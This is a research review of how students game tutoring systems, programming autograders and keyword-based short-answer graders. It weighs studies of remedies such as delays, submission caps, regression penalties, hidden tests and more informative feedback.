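How much students game a tutor depends partly on the lesson, not only on the student. Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, compared how well each predicts the amount of gaming. In a middle-school mathematics tutor, the lesson accounted for 55% of the variance and the student for 16%. In an algebra tutor, each accounted for 18%. Baker and colleagues still count the algebra result in favour of the lesson, because their model needed only 21 parameters for the lessons but 58 for the students, and a model with more parameters fits more of the random noise. Their argument is fair, but the algebra result is much weaker evidence than the middle-school result.

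Muldner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *An analysis of students gaming behaviors*. They built a gaming detector for the logs of six college physics classes that used Andes for homework and test preparation, and found that the student predicted gaming better than the problem did. This surprised them, so they repeated the comparison with high-school students who had used the Algebra Cognitive Tutor and got the same result. Their earlier conference paper, *An analysis of gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2010), reports that individual differences also affect where and how students game.

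The two groups may disagree partly because Baker's group compared students with whole lessons, while Muldner's group compared them with single problems. A lesson's gaming rate is an average over many problems, but a student may spend only a few minutes on one problem, so chance affects a single problem's rate more.

Neither comparison can detect the effect of a feature that all the lessons share. For example, if every sequence of hints in a tutor ends with the answer, that can't explain why students game one lesson more than another, even if it makes hint abuse possible. Differences between lessons can also hide the link between motivation and gaming. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which raw gaming rates correlated with only one measure of motivation, but gaming was strongly linked to a range of measures once the researchers controlled for the curriculum section each student was working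 on.

### What the most-gamed lessons have in common

Baker and colleagues studied why students game some tutor lessons more than others. Three tutor designers, a gaming researcher, a mathematics teacher and a curriculum designer listed 79 ways in which lessons can differ, such as the reading level of the hints and the share of multiple-choice steps. Baker and colleagues then coded about 20 algebra lessons for these features and used a detector to label about 1.2 million student actions as gaming or not.

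Many of the features tend to occur together, so the researchers combined them statistically into six factors. One factor predicted gaming and accounted for 29% of the variance between lessons. Lessons that scored high on it tended to be abstract, ambiguous or unclear:

- The same number stood for two different quantities, as when a worker earns $4 an hour for 4 hours.
- The hints referred to abstract principles, and reading them did not help students on later steps.
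- Students could not easily tell what the icons in the toolbar meant.
- The problems contained little text beyond the bare task, such as details meant to make a story interesting.

Students also gamed more when it was unclear where to enter the first step, and less in lessons that only involved solving equations. Together with the main factor, these two features accounted for 56% of the variance in gaming.

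The 56% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the features and measured their fit on the same few lessons. About four of the 79 features should also pass the usual significance test by chance alone, and only three passed it individually.

The 56% figure also covers only variance between lessons. In the algebra tutor, the lesson accounted for 18% of the overall variance in gaming, so the features would explain roughly 10% of the total (0.56 × 0.18). Baker described the model as almost six times better than any earlier attempt to explain gaming by students' individual traits, but this compares a share of the variance between lessons with a share of the variance between students.

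The finding about text has held up better, after a correction. The published paper said that students gamed lessons without problem text more than lessons with it. In *Erratum*, Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues traced this result to an analysis error. Among lessons with some text, students gamed more when there was less text, but they gamed lessons with no text less than this trend would predict.

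Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues found much the same pattern in *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming* (2025), using a newer detector and data from 3,361 MATHia students. Gaming averaged 19% in lessons with substantial text and 15% in the rest. But among the 134 lessons with substantial text, students gamed less when the problems were longer. Khanna and colleagues suggest that longer text may give struggling readers more context, so shortening a problem could make it harder to understand. Students gamed more when the wording was less predictable.

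They also found that weaker readers gamed more, with a correlation of −0.35 between predicted reading ability and gaming. The prediction came from students' performance in the tutor's introductory lesson, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. A student who rushed through that lesson and made errors would look like a poor reader, and might well rush through later lessons too.

### Making gaming slower or more costly

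The simplest remedy is to slow students down. In 2005, Murray and VanLehn made students wait ten seconds for a hint and advised them to ask only when they needed one. Students asked for fewer hints but, according to Vanacore and colleagues, did not perform better overall. Those who started with little knowledge may have done better, but the sample was small and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

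Fewer hint requests did not necessarily mean less gaming. Li, Zou and colleagues report in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* that the delay led students to find another way to game. Delays can also hurt students who use hints well, since a student with no idea how to start should ask for help immediately. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues note in *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* that attempts to make gaming impossible had made the help less useful for students who weren't gaming.

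Li and colleagues instead tried to make gaming less worthwhile. They worked on Kupei, a platform that after-school centres in China use for mathematics, English and science. Students had discovered two tricks. Some entered random answers in one practice set after another until the early questions came up again, when they could look up the answers in their history. Others opened a set to see the questions, quit to find the answers elsewhere, and came back within ten minutes to type them in.

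The redesign limited students to 15 problems on a topic per day, then made them wait 36 hours. Students who did badly on a set got a warning before their last chance that day. Students who answered too quickly and failed to reach basic mastery also had to go through a video or notes on the topic.

Li and colleagues compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after it, for 343 mathematics students and 345 English students. Quitting to find answers fell by about 64% in mathematics and 42% in English. Repeating sets until the same questions reappeared fell only slightly, possibly by chance. Students also slowed down after the warning. In mathematics, the average time per problem in the second set rose from 80 to 117 seconds, and even students who had never gamed slowed down.

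Accuracy also rose, from 60% to 66% in the first mathematics set and from 68% to 74% in the first English set. But these are scores inside the system, and no comparison group worked under the old rules at the same time, so the students may simply have reached easier topics. The study shows that one trick became less common after the redesign, but not that students learned more.

### Reacting to gaming

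A tutor can also leave its help unchanged until a student games. In 2006, Baker and colleagues tested an animated dog that looked pleased when a student made an effort and upset when the student gamed. Students who gamed also got extra exercises on the material they had skipped. Gaming fell, and Vanacore and colleagues report that students with the dog did better on a post-test than a control group.

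This is one of the few remedies with evidence of better learning on a separate test. Students received the dog's reactions and the exercises together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The exercises seem more likely to have improved learning, because they gave students another chance at practice they had avoided.

Li and colleagues note that nobody adopted the approach at scale. They suggest that it may have been too intrusive, or that writing suitable exercises for a whole year of lessons was too much work. The approach also depends on a detector that still works after the designers change the lessons.

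Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) and Xia and colleagues (2020) both found that students gamed a tutor less when they could see graphs of their own actions. Adding these graphs requires no new exercises. The graphs may encourage students to reflect, or may just remind them that the tutor is recording what they do. Neither study measured learning, and Vanacore and colleagues point out that students could learn to game the graphs too.

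Arroyo and colleagues (2007) got a more promising result by using the breaks between problems to show students how efficiently they were learning. Li and colleagues and Baker both report that gaming fell and learning improved. The timing of the display is worth testing, because students have no answer to extract during a break.

Metacognitive tutoring teaches students the subject and how to manage their own learning. Help-seeking tutors are one form of it, and they try to teach students when and how to ask for help. Roll and colleagues built a tutor that responded to gaming with messages recommending a better strategy. Li and colleagues report that this kind of advice reduced gaming but did not improve learning of the subject.

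Vanacore and colleagues cite a later study, by Aleven and colleagues (2016), that also found no learning gains when students had support in using the tutor's help. One possible reason is that the hints taught little. Asking for a hint at the right moment won't help a student if the hint is too abstract to use. Students in the 79-feature study also gamed more in lessons where reading the hints did little to improve their later performance.

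### Rewriting the lesson

If unclear lessons cause gaming, clearer ones should reduce it without having to detect or punish it. Baker planned to test this with an algebra lesson on systems of equations that students often gamed. One new version would use fewer purely abstract hints and add a giant arrow showing students where to work next. A second version would also add text to make the problems more interesting. Baker expected the extra text to reduce gaming but thought it might make it harder for students to transfer what they learned, because other research had suggested that interesting details can tie learning to a particular story.

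A randomised trial in MATHia has since tested clearer problem text. During the 2022–23 school year, 8,036 students completed either the original word problems in a seventh-grade lesson or versions rewritten to be easier to read. The weakest quarter of readers benefited most, mastering the content at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time with the rewritten problems.

Khanna and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that less gaming could not explain the improvement. The weaker readers gained most from the clearer text but gamed about as much with it as with the old text. The stronger readers gained little, and their gaming fell only slightly, from 8.4% to 7.6% of clips (0.08 standard deviations).

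The trial measured mastery and speed inside the tutor, so it does not show how much students could do unaided. It also tested only the wording of the problems, so abstract hints and confusing screens might still encourage gaming, as the 79-feature study suggested.

### Delaying help, or teaching through a game

A tutor can prevent hint abuse and repeated guessing by withholding hints and feedback until the end of an assignment. Vanacore and colleagues studied this using data on 1,976 students from a trial that randomly assigned seventh-graders to four programs for nine half-hour sessions.

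Two groups worked on the same 218 problems in ASSISTments. One could ask for hints at any time and keep trying until an answer was right. The other had one attempt at each problem and saw the feedback and hints only after finishing the set. The remaining groups played algebra games. In From Here to There!, students drag symbols to turn one expression into another in as few steps as possible. In DragonBox, they free a dragon by isolating its box, the equivalent of solving for x. The game introduces ordinary numbers and symbols gradually. Everyone took a ten-question algebra test before and after.

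The researchers could observe gaming only in the group with immediate help. To compare similar students across all four groups, they estimated each student's propensity to game, meaning how much that student would probably game if given immediate help. They worked out how test scores, attitudes, teacher and school predicted gaming in the first group, and applied the result to the others. The effect of switching a student from immediate help to another program is then

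effect = b + c × propensity

where b is the effect for a student of average propensity, which the model sets at 0, and c is how much the effect changes with each extra unit of propensity. For delayed help, b was −0.10 and c was 0.10. The table applies the fitted numbers to three kinds of student. Only about 5% of students had a propensity above 1.

| Effect on the algebra test compared with immediate help (standard deviations) | Low propensity (−1) | Average (0) | High propensity (1) |
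|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed help | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| From Here to There! | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| DragonBox | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |

Delaying help hurt most students and would benefit only the few with a gaming propensity above 1. The companion analysis by Vanacore and colleagues, which compared only the two ASSISTments groups, gave a similar result. The effect of immediate help was 0.18 standard deviations for the quarter of students least prone to gaming and −0.02 for the quarter most prone. The heaviest gamers therefore seem to benefit little from immediate help, but the evidence that it harms them is weak.

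In the trial, a student with a gaming propensity of 1 who had immediate help scored about 0.51 standard deviations below an otherwise similar student of average propensity. With delayed help, the gap was still about 0.41, even though those students had no hints to abuse and no second attempts. If these estimates are right, most of the gap comes from whatever makes students prone to gaming rather than from abusing hints or making repeated attempts.

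The estimates are uncertain, however, with a 90% probability that delayed help works better for students more prone to gaming than for others. Students with low test scores were also more likely to game, and the model did not let each program's effect vary separately with earlier attainment, so some of the pattern could reflect how much mathematics students knew rather than their tendency to game. For instance, From Here to There! helped students with the highest pre-test scores the most, and these students were also the least likely to game.

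DragonBox probably helped students however likely they were to game the system. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that it was less frustrating because it had a story and introduced symbols gradually, whereas From Here to There! has more abstract goals and leaves players to work out the scoring. This explanation fits the 79-feature study, but the games differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the trial which difference mattered.

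Richey and colleagues (2021) compared a third game, Decimal Point, with a version that taught the same decimal content without the game. Students who played the game gamed the system less and scored higher on post-tests, and the difference in gaming statistically accounted for the whole learning advantage. But greater interest in the game could have caused both the reduced gaming and the higher scores.

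Vanacore and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that the tutor withhold immediate help only while a student is gaming. Most students would keep help that benefits them, but if the detector wrongly flagged a student as gaming, that student would lose it. The researchers also warn that losing help could frustrate students, and frustration may be one reason they game.

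## What happens when programming students can resubmit until the tests pass?

Students who can resubmit a program as often as they like tend to get high marks, but some do so by trial and error. Teachers can sharply reduce the number of submissions by capping them or attaching a penalty. Studies of these limits used autograder marks instead of an unaided test, so they don't show whether students learn more. Giving students more feedback may also help, since some may resubmit so often because the feedback contains so little information.

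### How a test suite grades a program

A programming autograder checks that the student's code compiles or can otherwise run, then runs the teacher's tests on it. According to *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2025), the feedback is typically just the output of these tests. Students usually have no bottom-out hint to extract, so the nearest equivalent to gaming a tutor is systematic guessing, where a student changes something, submits the program and looks at the result.

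Suppose that an exercise asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, and a student submits this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]
    return best
```

The function goes through the list one position at a time and keeps the largest number so far in `best`. But the `- 1` makes the loop stop before it checks the last number. The student sees a failed test and suspects the `- 1`, without knowing what it does. Changing it to `+ 1` makes the program crash, because the loop runs past the end of the list. Deleting it makes both visible tests pass.

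| Test (invented example) | Expected | With `- 1` | With `+ 1` | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: 8, 3, 5 | 8 | 8 | crash | 8 |
| Visible: 3, 5, 8 | 8 | 5 | crash | 8 |
| Hidden: −4, −2, −9 | −2 | 0 | crash | 0 |

The student needed only three submissions and never had to work out which positions the loop covers. The program still has another fault, because `best` starts at 0. If every number in the list is negative, the function returns 0, which isn't in the list. Starting `best` at the first number in the list would fix this. The hidden test catches the fault, but without such a test the grader would accept the program.

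That student made an honest mistake, but others write code that fits only the tests. Kratzke (2019), in *Smart Like a Fox*, inspected 570 of more than 3,300 submissions from two first-semester Java courses and found 105 tricks. In 66 of them, the student had matched the test inputs to their expected outputs instead of solving the problem. For `largest`, this would mean a line that returns 8 whenever the list is 8, 3, 5. Six submissions called the teacher's model solution, whose name can appear in a compiler's error message, and two contained code meant to award marks directly. Kratzke mostly chose submissions that looked suspicious, such as those with unusually many conditions, so the figures don't show how common these tricks are.

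Students can raise their marks substantially through trial and error alone. *AutoER* (2022), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, describes a database course in which students built design diagrams instead of writing code. In the summer of 2021, they could submit a diagram as often as they liked during the final exam and see the mark each time. About half (21 of 41) lost marks on a resubmission at least six times. On average, these students started at 14% and finished with 91% after about 90 submissions, roughly a minute apart. Students whose marks never dropped started at 48% and finished with 99% after about 12 submissions. Resubmission reduced the gap between the two groups from 34 points to 8.

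A large number of submissions doesn't prove that a student is guessing, because someone who sensibly builds a program in small pieces and checks each one will also submit often. *Predicting student performance using data from an auto-grading system* (2021) reports a maximum of 211 submissions by one student for a single task, but the count alone doesn't show whether that student was guessing.

### A penalty for losing marks

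A drop in marks is a better sign of guessing than a high number of submissions, because it means the student submitted a change that made the program worse. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes a third-year software engineering course that penalized these drops. Students worked in pairs on programs of about 1,000 lines, and their instructors thought they were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts."

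In the winter of 2020, the teachers introduced a regression penalty. Each time a pair's mark fell from one submission to the next, the pair permanently lost half the size of the drop. A fall from 89% to 87%, for instance, capped the final mark at 99%. The teachers forgave each pair's worst drop. They told students to think of a submission as a release to a client, who would not want an update that removed features.

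| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the mark | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose mark fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Mean mark | 92% | 82% |

The typical pair did about as well as before, but the mean fell by ten points, so a minority must have done much worse. The penalties averaged only 1.45 points. Twelve pairs said they stopped at 90 to 95% because they didn't want to risk a drop in their score, although their first drop would not have been penalized. Another pair put off submitting until it missed the deadline and failed. But even if each of the twelve gave up ten points and the pair that missed the deadline scored zero, these cases and the penalties together would explain only about three of the ten points.

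Baniassad and colleagues suspect that marks were inflated in the earlier semester, when students could experiment on the grader without risk, and that the lower marks better reflected what students understood. This is possible, but marks would also have fallen if the penalty had kept weaker pairs from getting feedback they needed. An unaided test could have helped settle this, but the study didn't include one.

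Of the 241 students who answered a survey, 163 said they had become more cautious about submitting, and 83 said they tested their own code more. Fifty, or about a fifth, reported stress. Still, 76 spoke well of the penalties, including some who found them stressful. The researchers couldn't check how well students had tested their code, because many no longer handed in their tests.

The two groups also took the course in different semesters, and other rules changed along with the penalty. In autumn 2019, students could request a mark only once every 12 hours, and part of their mark depended on how much of their code their own tests covered. The teachers dropped both rules when they introduced the penalty. They also gave students some basic tests to run without risking a penalty, so students may have shifted some of their checking to those tests, though only 14 mentioned using them.

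The submission count for autumn 2019 is also imprecise, because it includes times when a pair was only saving its work to the shared repository, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from requests for a mark. The drop from 8.96 to 4.62 may therefore overstate how much students' reliance on the grader fell. The drop in score-lowering submissions is harder to attribute to this counting problem, since students knew that each one could now lose them marks.

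### Caps, waits and other costs

A cap on submissions is simpler than a regression penalty and seems to work about as well. In autumn 2021, the course in *AutoER* randomly assigned students either a cap of seven submissions or a regression penalty for a midterm exam question. Students with the cap submitted three times on average, and those with the penalty submitted five times, compared with 25 times in the summer course, which had no limit. Average marks were almost the same (95% with the cap and 94% with the penalty). When students could choose a rule for the final exam, 80% chose the cap. They scored higher than the others (71% compared with 62%), but this may only mean that stronger students preferred the cap.

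The final exam results also hint at score inflation. Three successive groups of students answered the same question. The 2020 group, who took the course before the autograder existed, averaged 74%. The average rose to 88% with unlimited submissions and fell back to 75% under the two limits. We would expect this pattern if unlimited submissions had raised marks without making students better at design. But the 2020 group had a different teacher, and the students with limits had half an hour less for the exam than those without.

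Other courses make students wait. Otter-Grader's *Rate Limiting* explains that teachers using this grading tool can, for example, allow five submissions a day, after which the software hides the results. CSE 160's *rate limit* describes a course where students must wait an hour between submissions, and the hour starts again if they submit too early. The course gives limited computing resources as a reason, so these rules aren't always meant to make students think.

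Butler and Herman (2023), in *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, compared a waiting period with a points penalty for resubmissions in a second-year computer architecture course. In the spring, students could make one submission for full credit every 12 hours. In the autumn, they could make two for full credit, and each further attempt earned less credit, until none remained. The share of first submissions that were correct was significantly higher in the autumn for 7 of the 16 assignment parts compared, rising from 53% to 76% in one of them.

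A first submission is better evidence of what students can do than a final mark, because they haven't yet had any feedback from the autograder. They could still get help before submitting, though, by working in groups on most assignments and running some tests the teachers supplied. The autumn students also earned a bonus for finishing early, so the point penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

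At the start of the autumn semester, 166 of 248 students chose the 12-hour wait over losing points. Many said the wait would encourage them to start early, often because starting early would give them more attempts at full credit. This suggests they still planned to use the autograder to test their code.

Feedback at fixed times also prevents rapid guessing. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) describes a course that tried it in 2019 with 952 students. Anyone who submitted a project before either of two optional deadlines got feedback when that deadline passed. In 2020, 918 students could get immediate feedback during the last five days of the project. They had two submissions per task without penalty, and each further submission carried a 10% penalty, up to a maximum of 70%. Average marks were similar,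 at 87% with scheduled feedback and 89% with immediate feedback.

The optional deadlines may have mattered more to students who had failed the first half of the course. Among these students, those who submitted in time for the first round of feedback averaged 73% on the project, compared with 40% for those who submitted only at the end. But students who start early are probably better organised in other ways, so we can't credit the whole gap to the feedback. Students also seemed to like the schedule. In 2019, 88% agreed that they received helpful feedback on the course, compared with 72% in 2020, when the pandemic moved about half of the semester online.

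Limits on submissions don't always change behaviour as teachers intend. Leinonen and colleagues cite a study by Irwin and Edwards in which each submission used some of a student's "energy", which slowly returned, as in a mobile game. The researchers hoped that this would make students start earlier, but the students just submitted less. A system by Bouvier and colleagues that sent feedback once a night had a more useful effect, as fewer students submitted after the deadline.

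A teacher can also give unlimited feedback without letting resubmission raise the mark. In the course described in *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015), students could resubmit assessed work as often as they liked, but only the first submission counted. This removes the reward for guessing, but it also means a careless slip lowers the mark, and it may leave students with little reason to correct their work. Still, some students resubmit when no marks are at stake. On one set of voluntary exercises in the same course, 87 of 316 students submitted four times or more.

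### Hidden tests and students' own tests

Hiding a test prevents students from writing code that fits only that test, but they may learn very little when they fail it. Felienne, a researcher in programming education, blames an excessive fear of fraud for vague feedback, such as telling students only that three of four tests passed. Kratzke also objects to hiding the inputs and expected results, because students should know why they lost marks.

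Kratzke recommends random tests instead, with new inputs each time. Memorised answers are then useless, so the grader can safely show a student which input caused the failure. The teacher still has to make sure the random inputs include the difficult cases. A generator that produced only positive numbers would never reveal the fault in `largest`.

Hidden tests may work better if teachers introduce them gradually. Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity*, increased the share of hidden tests during a course for mechanical engineers and removed the autograder by the end, which gives students practice in working without it. But only 6 of the 177 students answered a survey about the project and 10 answered one about the individual assignments, too few to show whether the plan worked.

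Teachers can also give marks for tests that students write themselves, often based on coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Baniassad and colleagues had done this before they introduced the penalty, but coverage often lagged behind marks for the program. Students seemed to be writing their tests after using the autograder to confirm that their code worked.

Coverage is also easy to achieve without finding faults. For example, a single test with the list 3, 5, 8 runs every line of `largest` but doesn't reveal that the function fails on negative numbers. A stricter method runs the students' tests on deliberately faulty programs and counts how many faults the tests catch. To catch the fault in `largest`, a student would have to think of a list with no positive numbers, which is the kind of reasoning that resubmission lets students avoid.

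### The case for more informative feedback

Caps and penalties make sense if students resubmit because feedback is too easy to get. They may instead resubmit because it is too vague to help them. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, studied this with 46 students in a second programming course. They randomly divided the students among three lab groups, all of which could submit as often as they liked. Each group received a different amount of feedback:

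| Feedback when a test failed | Students | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test checked | 16 | 70% | 64% | 80% |
| Also the expected and actual output | 15 | 95% | 86% | 84% |
| Also a hint for common mistakes | 15 | 95% | 94% | 92% |

For the first version of `largest`, the least informative message would state only that the test had failed. A more informative one would add that the function should have returned 8 for the list 3, 5, 8 but returned 5. A hint might suggest checking where the loop stops.

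Students who didn't see the outputs scored significantly lower than those who did. They also submitted more often, especially in the last three days before the deadline. Hao and colleagues think it more likely that these students weren't getting the help they needed than that they were gaming the system, although the logs alone might suggest gaming. If they are right, a cap on submissions would have taken away what little feedback these students had.

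Hints made no significant difference, perhaps because they covered only the five most common mistakes for each test. The groups were also too small to rule out a useful effect. On each of the last two assignments, students with hints averaged about eight points more than those who saw only the outputs.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Each type of feedback went to a single lab group, so other differences between the groups, such as how much their members helped each other, could have affected the results. The scores also came from assignments that students completed with the feedback in front of them, so they don't show who could have written the next program alone. The expected outputs that helped these students are also what Kratzke's students needed to hard-code their answers, though random tests would make hard-coding much harder.

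More informative feedback can only help students who read it. Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, studied how often 199 students in an introductory Python course at five American community colleges opened their feedback, and whether their scores then improved. Each submission's feedback was on its own web page, and the course logged whether the student opened it. Students never opened 28% of the pages. When students resubmitted after falling short of full marks, their score rose 38.5% of the time if they had opened the feedback and 33.8% of the time if they had not.

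This was an observational study in which students decided whether to open the feedback, so it can show that opening the feedback is associated with better scores, but not that it causes them. Students who open it may be more careful. The number of times a student opened feedback on a project had a correlation of 0.27 with the project score, but the estimated hours spent on the project had a slightly higher one (0.34), so effort might explain both the feedback use and the scores. The difference of 4.7 points is also less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the test treated submissions as independent even when they came from the same student.

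Few studies have tested what students can do once the feedback is gone. In *Studying The Impact Of Auto-Graders Giving Immediate Feedback In Programming Assignments*, Mitra (2023) found that students who used immediate feedback still learned to test programs independently. Mitra also concluded that the feedback helped students learn, although Zhang and colleagues cite the study among those that found no improvement on later tests or assignments.

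*Adaptive Immediate Feedback Can Improve Novice Programming Engagement and Intention to Persist* (Marwan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with 25 high-school students at two summer camps. While 12 of them worked on two drawing programs, software continuously checked their code, turned each goal green when they achieved it and red if they later broke it, and showed encouraging messages. The other 13 worked without this feedback. Everyone then had 45 minutes for a harder program with no feedback or hints. After adjusting for a pre-test, the researchers estimated that the students who had received feedback completed 73% of the goals, compared with 48% for the others.

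That is a difference of more than one goal in five, but with so few students it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The feedback may have helped mainly by keeping students at work, since those who had it were idle for about 4% of the time on the first two programs, compared with 23% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the coloured goals from that of the encouraging messages. It also tested students soon after they practised, so it doesn't show how much they would have remembered weeks later.

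## How do students answer a short-answer grader, and what do its mistakes teach them?

Students tend to assume that a short-answer grader looks for keywords, so many imitate the wording of sample answers. There is little sign that they often win marks by deliberately fooling it. The grader's mistakes seem to be a bigger problem, because students usually believe the grader when it marks a wrong answer correct, and are then less likely to correct the error.

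Most of the evidence comes from an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which enrols about 600 students at a time. In some homework and exam questions, students read a few lines of Python and explain in one sentence what the code does. The course began grading these explanations automatically in 2019.

### How a grader weighs words

*Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP* (Fowler, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the course's grader. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each question, the researchers labelled 500 to 600 earlier answers as right or wrong. The software then picked out the most frequent words and pairs of adjacent words in those answers and gave each one a weight. The weight tends to be positive for words typical of right answers and negative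 for words typical of wrong ones.

To grade a new answer, the software corrects the spelling, finds the listed words and pairs, and adds up their weights:

score = starting value + weights of the words and pairs present

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

It accepts the answer if the probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.

Suppose students have to explain a correct version of `largest`, the function that returns the largest number in a list. The grader's score starts at −2. The word "largest" has a weight of 2, "number" and "list" have 0.5 each, the pair "largest number" has 1, and "smallest" has −3. All other words have a weight of 0.

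| Answer (invented example) | Actually right? | Score | Probability | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the largest number in the list | Yes | 2.0 | 0.88 | Right |
| Returns the position of the largest number in the list | No | 2.0 | 0.88 | Right |
| Returns the value in the list that no other value exceeds | Yes | −1.5 | 0.18 | Wrong |
| Returns the largest number in the list, not the smallest | Yes | −1.0 | 0.27 | Wrong |

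The second answer is a false positive. For the list 3, 5, 8, the function returns 8, not its position, but too few earlier students wrote "position" for the word to have a weight. The third answer is a false negative because it expresses the idea without using the expected words. The fourth is also a false negative, because "smallest" usually appears in wrong answers and the software can't detect that "not" reverses its meaning.

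The real grader made similar mistakes. It rejected "returns the largest variable" but accepted such answers when the researchers replaced "variable" with "number". It also made errors on answers like "whether the variable is even or odd", which contain both the expected word and its opposite.

Even so, the grader was about as accurate as the course's teaching assistants. It agreed with the researchers' careful marking on 87% of answers to a spring 2020 exam, while eight assistants ranged from 66% to 93%. It marked 15% of incorrect answers as correct and 10% of correct answers as incorrect.

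These error rates come from an older, very simple grader, so they don't describe the best software now available. But newer methods have not always done much better. *Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared graders including GPT-4 and found that most were 86 to 88% accurate. Hardy's meta-analysis, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), still calls short-answer scoring "stubbornly hard" for language models.

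### What students think the grader does

For *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021), Hsu, Li and colleagues surveyed 49 students on the course in spring 2020 and interviewed another 22. Over 75% of the participants thought the grader looked for keywords. This is roughly right, but few mentioned pairs of words, and only one suggested that some words could count against an answer.

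The students also misjudged the grader's mistakes:

| | Students' average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked right that were right | 85% | 76% |
| Answers marked wrong that were wrong | 55% | 94% |
| Right answers marked wrong | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers marked right | 17% | 15% |

The actual figures imply that only about 35 of every 100 answers were right. The grader accepted about 31 of those and about 10 of the 65 wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of its ticks were mistaken. Its crosses were much more reliable. Students believed the opposite, trusting the ticks too much and the crosses far too little.

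The students' average estimate for wrong answers marked right looks accurate, but 19 of the 22 interviewees said they had never considered that this could happen. Right answers marked wrong (false negatives) are easier to notice, because a student who loses a mark has a reason to look for an explanation. Students also complained about false negatives on the course forum, and seven interviewees said they had often heard about them from others.

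Some of those complaints were probably mistaken. Azad, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, studied an exam in the same course in autumn 2019. Of the 203 students who received no credit for their explanation, 69 appealed after seeing the sample answers, but only four of those 69 had answered correctly. Three of the 134 who didn't appeal had also answered correctly. These numbers are too small for the difference between the two rates (5.8% and 2.2%) to show that students could tell when they had been wrongly denied credit.

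### Writing for the grader

Students formed their theories largely from the sample answers, which the software showed after every submission. Thirteen of the 22 interviewees said they had learned to cater to the grader by imitating these samples and noticing what it accepted. Half thought it preferred technical terms, such as "concatenate" over "combine words".

Some of this catering may have been useful practice. Nine interviewees had learned standard ways of describing common patterns in code, which is close to what the questions are meant to teach. A student who writes "concatenate" to get the answer marked correct still has to recognise when the code concatenates something.

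Other strategies had less to do with reading code. Four interviewees tried to memorise sample answers or their keywords in case the same questions came up again. One wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, unaware that extra words could lower the score. On most questions, longer answers tended to score worse. Some students who felt they already understood the code resented spending time learning how to phrase it, and one said it felt like "just a guessing game".

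Nine of the 22 interviewees wanted the course to teach them how to write for the grader. Hsu and colleagues were uneasy about this, since students are supposed to learn to understand code, not to satisfy a particular program. But they argued that telling students more about how the grader works could discourage bad strategies. For instance, a student who knows that some words have negative weights has less reason to pack an answer with keywords. This seems sensible for a student who understands the code, but the same information could help one who half understands it to choose words the grader is less likely to penalize.

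Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, tested a version of this advice with 155 students on an introductory programming course. GPT-4 graded the students' answers and gave written feedback. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the grader judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords, and that it was about as accurate as a human grader. They also advised this group to reword rejected answers.

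Students in this group rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 in the control group. They did no better on a short unaided test. Neither group improved significantly between the pre-test and the post-test, which had only five questions each, so the activity was probably too brief to reveal a difference in learning. The trial didn't compare how the two groups worded their answers, so we don't know whether the explanation changed students' strategies or only their opinion of the grader.

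### Do students fool it on purpose?

Students might be able to get marks from a grader that looks for words by writing a string of keywords that makes no sense. Three interviewees in Hsu and colleagues' study suspected this would work, but nobody reported a successful attempt, and 15 of the 22 thought gaming the grader would take at least as much effort as answering properly. A student usually has to know roughly what the code does to choose the right keywords.

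This is useful but limited evidence against the idea that students routinely fool the grader. The interviewees were volunteers, none reported below-average results, and they spoke to the researchers before receiving their final grades. A student who had gamed the grader had good reasons not to volunteer or not to admit it.

Fowler and colleagues found that some students on the same course gamed the homework in an easier way, by typing meaningless answers just to see the sample answers. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and the questions came from pools of 8 to 12, so a student could get the same question again after seeing its sample answer. This resembles hint abuse, with the sample answer as the bottom-out hint. The researchers added a filter that withheld the sample answers unless the student seemed to have made a real attempt, and they stopped students from selecting and copying the sample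 text.

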